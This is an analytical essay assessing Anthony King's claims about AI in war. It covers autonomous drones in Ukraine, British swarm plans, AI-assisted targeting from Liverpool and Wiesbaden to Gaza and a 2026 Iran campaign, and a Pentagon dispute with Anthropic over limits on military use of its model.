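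Luke Moffett, who has written a book on military algorithms, described the drones as "completely beyond the control" of their operators. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) also wrote that the drone had miscalculated its flight path. But people had picked the petrol station, so they lost control only at launch, after making the most important choice.

King had thought it would be very hard to train a drone to operate autonomously in a town, but the drone in this strike reached a particular site in a city and was looking for a particular type of object. A Ukrainian expert told Kramer that its makers had trained it in virtual reality, which is one answer to King's question about where the data would come from. But the drone hit a wall, and a propane tank is an easy target because it does not move or hide and looks much the same everywhere. King's harder problem was telling soldiers from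 civilians, and nothing in the strike suggests that Russia has solved it.

It is also weak evidence about swarms. The drone was one of a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. They may simply have followed similar programmed routes.

Other reports are closer to what King doubted:

| Reported event | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024: Ukrainian drones kill Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight | Autonomous attacks on people |
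| 2025: three Ukrainian drones coordinate the timing of a strike among themselves | A very small swarm |
| May 2026: Russian V2U drones with AI controls attack petrol stations in Kharkiv | Repeated use in cities |

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) carried the first report but treated it as unconfirmed. Firstpost relayed the second from The Wall Street Journal. The third comes from Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). The V2U may be the most important of these for King's argument, because CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* described V2U drones choosing targets independently and using visual markings to coordinate as a group.

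Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser quoted by Gwara Media, expects jamming to push both sides further in this direction. Jamming can cut a piloted drone's radio link or satellite navigation, but a drone that steers by its own camera needs neither. An army may therefore accept an autonomous drone that often misses if the enemy can jam its piloted ones. In his case against swarms, King focuses more on what the technology can do than on this pressure.

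In June 2025, King wrote that "true autonomy" was rare in combat and would remain so. It was probably rare then, and most drones still have pilots, but his prediction looks much less certain after 2026. The word "true" also makes the claim harder to test, much like the British definition that Russell criticised. The Zaporizhzhia drone was autonomous if an autonomous weapon only has to choose its final target, but not if it also has to choose its own mission.

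### Replacing commanders

A machine that can recognise a fuel tank cannot necessarily run a campaign. King argued in the 2023 review that commanders need judgement to interpret many different kinds of information and balance military aims against political ones. He relied on an article by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, two scholars of technology and security, who found that AI works best for simple decisions with very good data. He added that managers at Google and Amazon, which have more data than almost anyone, did not expect an algorithm to make their strategic decisions.

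His account of AI was dated when he wrote it. His list of successes ended with AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, although chatbots built on large language models were already in wide use. These models can work with reports, maps and messages together, so the variety of the information is a weaker objection than it was. The political part of his argument has held up better. Even with better predictions, someone still has to decide how many casualties a town is worth and answer for that decision.

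Payne, whom King counts among his opponents, also expected machines to be limited strategists, so the two are closer on this point than King's review suggests. Simona Soare raised a more difficult objection when King launched his 2025 book at the National Army Museum. King told the audience that AI would not automate war. According to the University of Exeter, Soare, who has run experiments and simulations with armed forces, replied that AI might soon filter information in a way that shaped, or even determined, how a commander thinks. King's argument that machines cannot replace commanders does not address this possibility, in which a general would still give the orders but would choose among options that software had selected.

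### Troops and British swarms

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for heavy investment in drones and autonomous systems. It said that counting people and platforms was an "outdated and inadequate" way to measure military strength. King responded in The Conversation that June, in an article that Caithness Business reprinted as *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare* (2025). He agreed that drones had made large manoeuvres at the front almost impossible, but thought the review "vastly overexaggerates" what AI and autonomy can do.

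King's main complaint was about troop numbers. He put Ukraine's front-line combat forces at about 300,000 and Russia's combat troops in Ukraine at about 400,000, and estimated that the two sides had suffered nearly 1.3 million casualties. Britain planned to keep its regular forces at 136,000, including 73,000 in the army, and to increase its active reserves by 20%. King doubted that this would be enough to fight and win any war in the coming decade. He wrote that even if autonomous swarms appeared, they would still need programmers and operators behind the front.

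The casualty figures are strong evidence that a long war needs replacement soldiers. They do not show how large the British army should be, because Britain would expect to fight alongside allies and has no land border with Russia. King's comparison is most convincing as a reply to the review itself, which told Britain to prepare for a long war between states. Armies lose many soldiers in such a war, however good their drones are.

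The government has since committed itself further to swarms. Its Defence Investment Plan promises to use "AI-enabled swarms", according to Robert Tollast's RUSI commentary, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*. Tollast thinks the present technology is better described as one operator controlling many vehicles. He found that swarms had not yet fought on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, which supports King's scepticism about how near they are.

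British soldiers are already testing drone swarms. Forces News reported that the first phase of an army project on land drone swarms ended in April 2026 and produced a system for experiments. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes how Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain. Woodland is a better test than an air show, but the trial was still an exercise on a training area.

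Tollast's figures also show how King's argument about manpower might weaken. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems, and today one person can control 100. If that ratio keeps rising, an army will need far fewer pilots for each attack. The total number of people it needs will fall less sharply, because in Ukraine each drone operator depends on drivers, engineers, communications specialists and people who assemble the bombs.

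## What King says armies use AI for, and the role of technology companies

King argues that armies use AI mainly to process data for planning, targeting and cyber operations. According to the University of Exeter, he said at his book launch that armed forces had already brought civilian technicians into their operational headquarters to make this work. He considers this organisational change at least as important as the software.

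### How software helps to find a target

Targeting, which officers also call the kill chain, is the staff process of finding, identifying, choosing and striking targets. Suppose an enemy headquarters has moved into a farmhouse. Its officers use radios and phones, vehicles come and go, and a drone films the yard. Software gathers these traces and matches those that come from the same place. A program trained on labelled images marks the vehicles in the video and suggests what they are. An analyst compares this with other evidence, such as an intercepted call, and decides whether the building is a headquarters. Staff then choose a weapon, estimate how many civilians the strike might kill and take the target to a commander, who approves or rejects it. After a strike, they check new images to see what it hit.

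RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says AI can help with nearly all of these steps, including matching weapons to targets and estimating civilian harm. Several Western armed forces promise "appropriate" human involvement, which is a flexible standard. A person may make the final decision after software has found the target, ranked it and proposed the weapon.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, at first covered only the analysis of drone video. Google worked on it, but after its employees protested, the company decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company that Peter Thiel helped found in 2003, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data and helps officers approve strikes. NATO acquired a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

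### Liverpool, 2020

The first of two case studies in King's article *Digital Targeting* is about COVID-19 testing in Liverpool. In November 2020 about 2,000 soldiers under 8 Engineer Brigade went to the city to help test people without symptoms. They could not put a test centre on every street. Their commander, Brigadier Joe Fossey, asked where the virus was, where his soldiers were and where they needed to be. King treats this as a targeting problem, even though there was no human enemy.

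The brigade first opened test sites where the council had already agreed access, which one officer called "a bit of a knee-jerk reaction". Two mapping specialists then looked for better locations. They started with population density, then added health records from a regional data system and measurements of the virus in waste water. The waste water measurements could reveal infections among people who had not taken a test, but some districts had no readings. The specialists' "neglect map" showed who had gone longest without a test site within 15 minutes' walk, and that the operation had favoured richer areas.

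The brigade calculated that a mobile site had to be within 800 metres of people's homes. A straight line on a map is shorter than the actual walk, so the specialists estimated distances along the streets, using a method named after Manhattan's grid. For example, a home 600 metres east and 500 metres south of a site is about 780 metres away in a straight line but 1,100 metres away on foot.

King gives contradictory figures for the results. He first writes that infections fell "to around a fifth" and hospital cases "to around a quarter", which would be falls of around 80% and 75%, but later gives falls of 20% and 43%. The University of Liverpool's *Liverpool Covid-SMART Community Testing Pilot* (2021), the city's evaluation, estimated that testing reduced cases by 21% up to mid-December compared with other areas, so King probably meant that infections fell "by" a fifth.

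That evaluation found no statistically significant effect on hospital admissions, but later analyses did. In *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022) estimated a fall of 43% for the month when the army was helping and 25% for the whole period to 2 January. King's 43% is therefore correct for the month of army help, although he describes a 90-day operation and the brigade handed over the test sites on 3 December.

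These studies measured the effect of offering tests to a whole city alongside a large publicity campaign, so they do not show how much the brigade's choice of sites added. In the first month, people in the poorest fifth of the population took tests at about half the rate of those in the richest fifth. Angela Raffle, a public health consultant quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to full report on the Liverpool COVID-SMART Community Testing pilot* (2021), drew this lesson from the evaluation: "Do not impose piecemeal testing initiatives each run by separate agencies".

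Liverpool is also a doubtful example of AI. King concedes that the brigade "did not routinely employ machine learning programs", and most of what he describes is mapping and arithmetic. The case better supports his argument about organisation. At first, the health service did not want to share its data with the army. That changed because of Fossey's close relationship with Iain Buchan, the professor who had led the design of the regional data system. King relied on interviews with both men for this part of his account, and Buchan also co-authored the 2022 hospital study.

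### Wiesbaden, 2022

The second case, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, is much closer to war. In 2022 the corps ran the American headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany, that supported Ukraine. Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps until that year, had used Maven in Afghanistan and told senior officers, "We are never going back". He appointed a civilian chief technology officer. His successor, Christopher Donahue, created a data cell of civilian and military experts and hired Jared Summers, who had worked for the oil company Exxon. The corps still lacked the expertise to write all the software it needed, so it relied on Palantir.

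King argues that this arrangement helped Ukraine find Russian headquarters far behind the front, using satellite images, decrypted messages and social media posts. His main example is a strike near Izyum on 1 May 2022, which he thinks probably resulted from an American-run targeting process. He writes that the strike killed a Russian general and about 20 staff officers and slightly wounded Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces.

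King's main example is a poor one. Much of the process is secret, and King partly reconstructed it from a Washington Post article by David Ignatius, who had seen Palantir's software demonstrated in Kyiv. King suggests that the Ukrainians probably used HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, but the first of those did not reach Ukraine until late June. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that American officials had tried to protect the target because they feared war with Russia. It said they had kept Gerasimov's trip secret from the Ukrainians and, when the Ukrainians found out anyway, asked them to call off the attack, but the Ukrainians replied that they had already launched it.

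King's general claim has held up better. In 2025 the same newspaper published a long account of American officers in Wiesbaden giving Ukraine the locations of Russian targets. It is harder to say how much of this depended on AI, because satellites, intercepted calls and human analysts also contributed. King is careful about Palantir's own claims. Thiel said the company had been essential to finding Osama bin Laden, but King thinks it played a small role at best.

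### The military-tech complex

*AI, Automation, and War* extends the argument with interviews from the United States, Britain and Israel. King chose these countries partly because he could get access to their armed forces, so his evidence cannot show whether the Chinese or Russian armed forces are changing in the same way.

The book begins with what AI can do and what governments want from it, then turns to technology companies and their close links with special forces. Planning, targeting and cyber operations each have a chapter. According to Nimra Javed, who reviewed the book for Australian Outlook, King compares planning software to a digital map, which helps commanders understand a situation but does not command for them. The cyber chapter also covers influence campaigns, including those of the Armenian diaspora during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. King objects to the popular phrase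 "human-machine team" because it treats software as a colleague. He sees a team of officers and civilian engineers instead.

He calls this partnership the military-tech complex. The name is adapted from "military-industrial complex", the term President Eisenhower used in his 1961 farewell address to warn about the political influence of the armed forces and arms manufacturers. Manufacturers in Eisenhower's time delivered finished tanks and aircraft, but targeting software needs constant revision as new data arrive and the enemy changes its behaviour, so the supplier's engineers have to stay close to the operation.

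King makes the contrast a little too sharp, since manufacturers' technicians also worked at American air bases in Vietnam. But an engineer who changes how a program ranks targets might have a say in which building is bombed, while a technician who keeps a jet flying has none. Engineers in command posts may also lose their legal protection from attack, because civilians lose it under the laws of war while they take a direct part in the fighting. Javed thought the subject needed more detailed research.

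Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, reviewed the book favourably in Foreign Affairs in 2026. He complained that much writing about AI and war was "hyperbolic and speculative" and found it refreshing to read a book about current practice. He also noted that military contracts helped to start the digital revolution, but armed forces now depend on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose commercial interests are global. Unlike most arms manufacturers, Microsoft does not have its own government as its main customer, so its interests may differ more from those of the state.

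### Approving a machine's choice

King's evidence from Gaza is the hardest test of his claim that people remain in charge. The Israeli army has used systems called the Gospel, to propose buildings for attack, and Lavender, to identify suspected militants. The Gospel raised the number of new targets from at most 100 a year to 100 a day. Lavender raised it to 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before they authorised a strike. Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University took these figures from King's book.

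At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve a whole day's list in under two and a half hours. The check would catch a mistake only if Lavender had picked a woman, so it did not protect men wrongly identified as militants. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine +972 in 2024. The army replied that its analysts examine each target independently.

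Alnajar concluded that the human role at this speed "narrows to ratifying what the algorithm has already selected". He also criticised King for mentioning automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily) only once and never applying it to his own cases. King answers that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice".

King's answer shows that the machine has not taken over. People decided to use Lavender, how long each check should last and how many civilian deaths to accept, so commanders can't blame the software. His answer is less helpful for deciding which people are responsible. Critics of collective command had already complained that sharing decisions blurs responsibility, and adding company engineers makes this worse. Ioannis Kalpouzos argued in *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (Jacobin, 2026) that armies keep just enough procedural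 "human control" to deflect responsibility. A junior officer who had 20 seconds for a check could be blamed for a system that senior officers designed.

The answer also leaves open whether the officer could have prevented a mistake. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Relying on a machine does not meet that duty if the reviewer has no time to check and sees only the evidence the machine selected. Armies could find out whether the review is only a formality by recording how often reviewers reject proposed targets and testing whether they approve known errors.

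### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Georgia Tech (2026). They used Maven and Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to find and prioritize targets. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also helped choose the weapons. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, the total had passed 13,000 targets by 9 April, an average of more than 300 a day.

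Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts had needed six months to prepare 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person had now done the equivalent in two weeks, Rudaw reported. He was advertising his product, but his figures imply that each target might receive only about eight minutes of human attention, down from between six and thirteen working days, even if that one person worked ten hours every day.

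The official account of the war fits King's thesis. According to Chatham House, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) used King's book to argue that people should look at the organisation around Maven as well as its technical abilities. Kurilla's career supports that approach. He was an early enthusiast for Maven, and after leaving XVIII Airborne Corps he ran Cooper's command until 2025, shortly before the war.

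Cooper's assurance does not specify how long people spent on each decision or what they checked. The first day's total is weak evidence of haste, because American planners could have prepared many of those targets long before. The following weeks matter more because staff then had to find new targets. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly".

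On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to Klare, American officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show that AI selected the school. FACT UK's *CONTENT NOTE* refers to reports that Maven was involved, but American forces used Maven for much of the campaign, so its involvement would not explain the error. An out-of-date record or an analyst's mistake could have put the school on a target list without AI. To determine AI's role, investigators would need records of what the software proposed and what the reviewers saw.

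### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While the Pentagon was preparing for this war, it was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The company refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either but insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

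The dispute supports King's view that technology companies can now influence how a state fights. A company that sells artillery shells has little control over their use after delivery, but Anthropic could attach conditions to a model that the military was still using. The government, in turn, could threaten Anthropic's other business and turn to a competitor, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. But the government could not replace Claude immediately, and American forces kept using it in Iran.

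King worries about private companies gaining influence over war, but in this case the company wanted tighter limits on autonomous weapons than the government would accept. However, voters cannot remove a company's directors, and another supplier may agree to looser terms. If Congress wrote limits into law, they would apply no matter which company held the contract.
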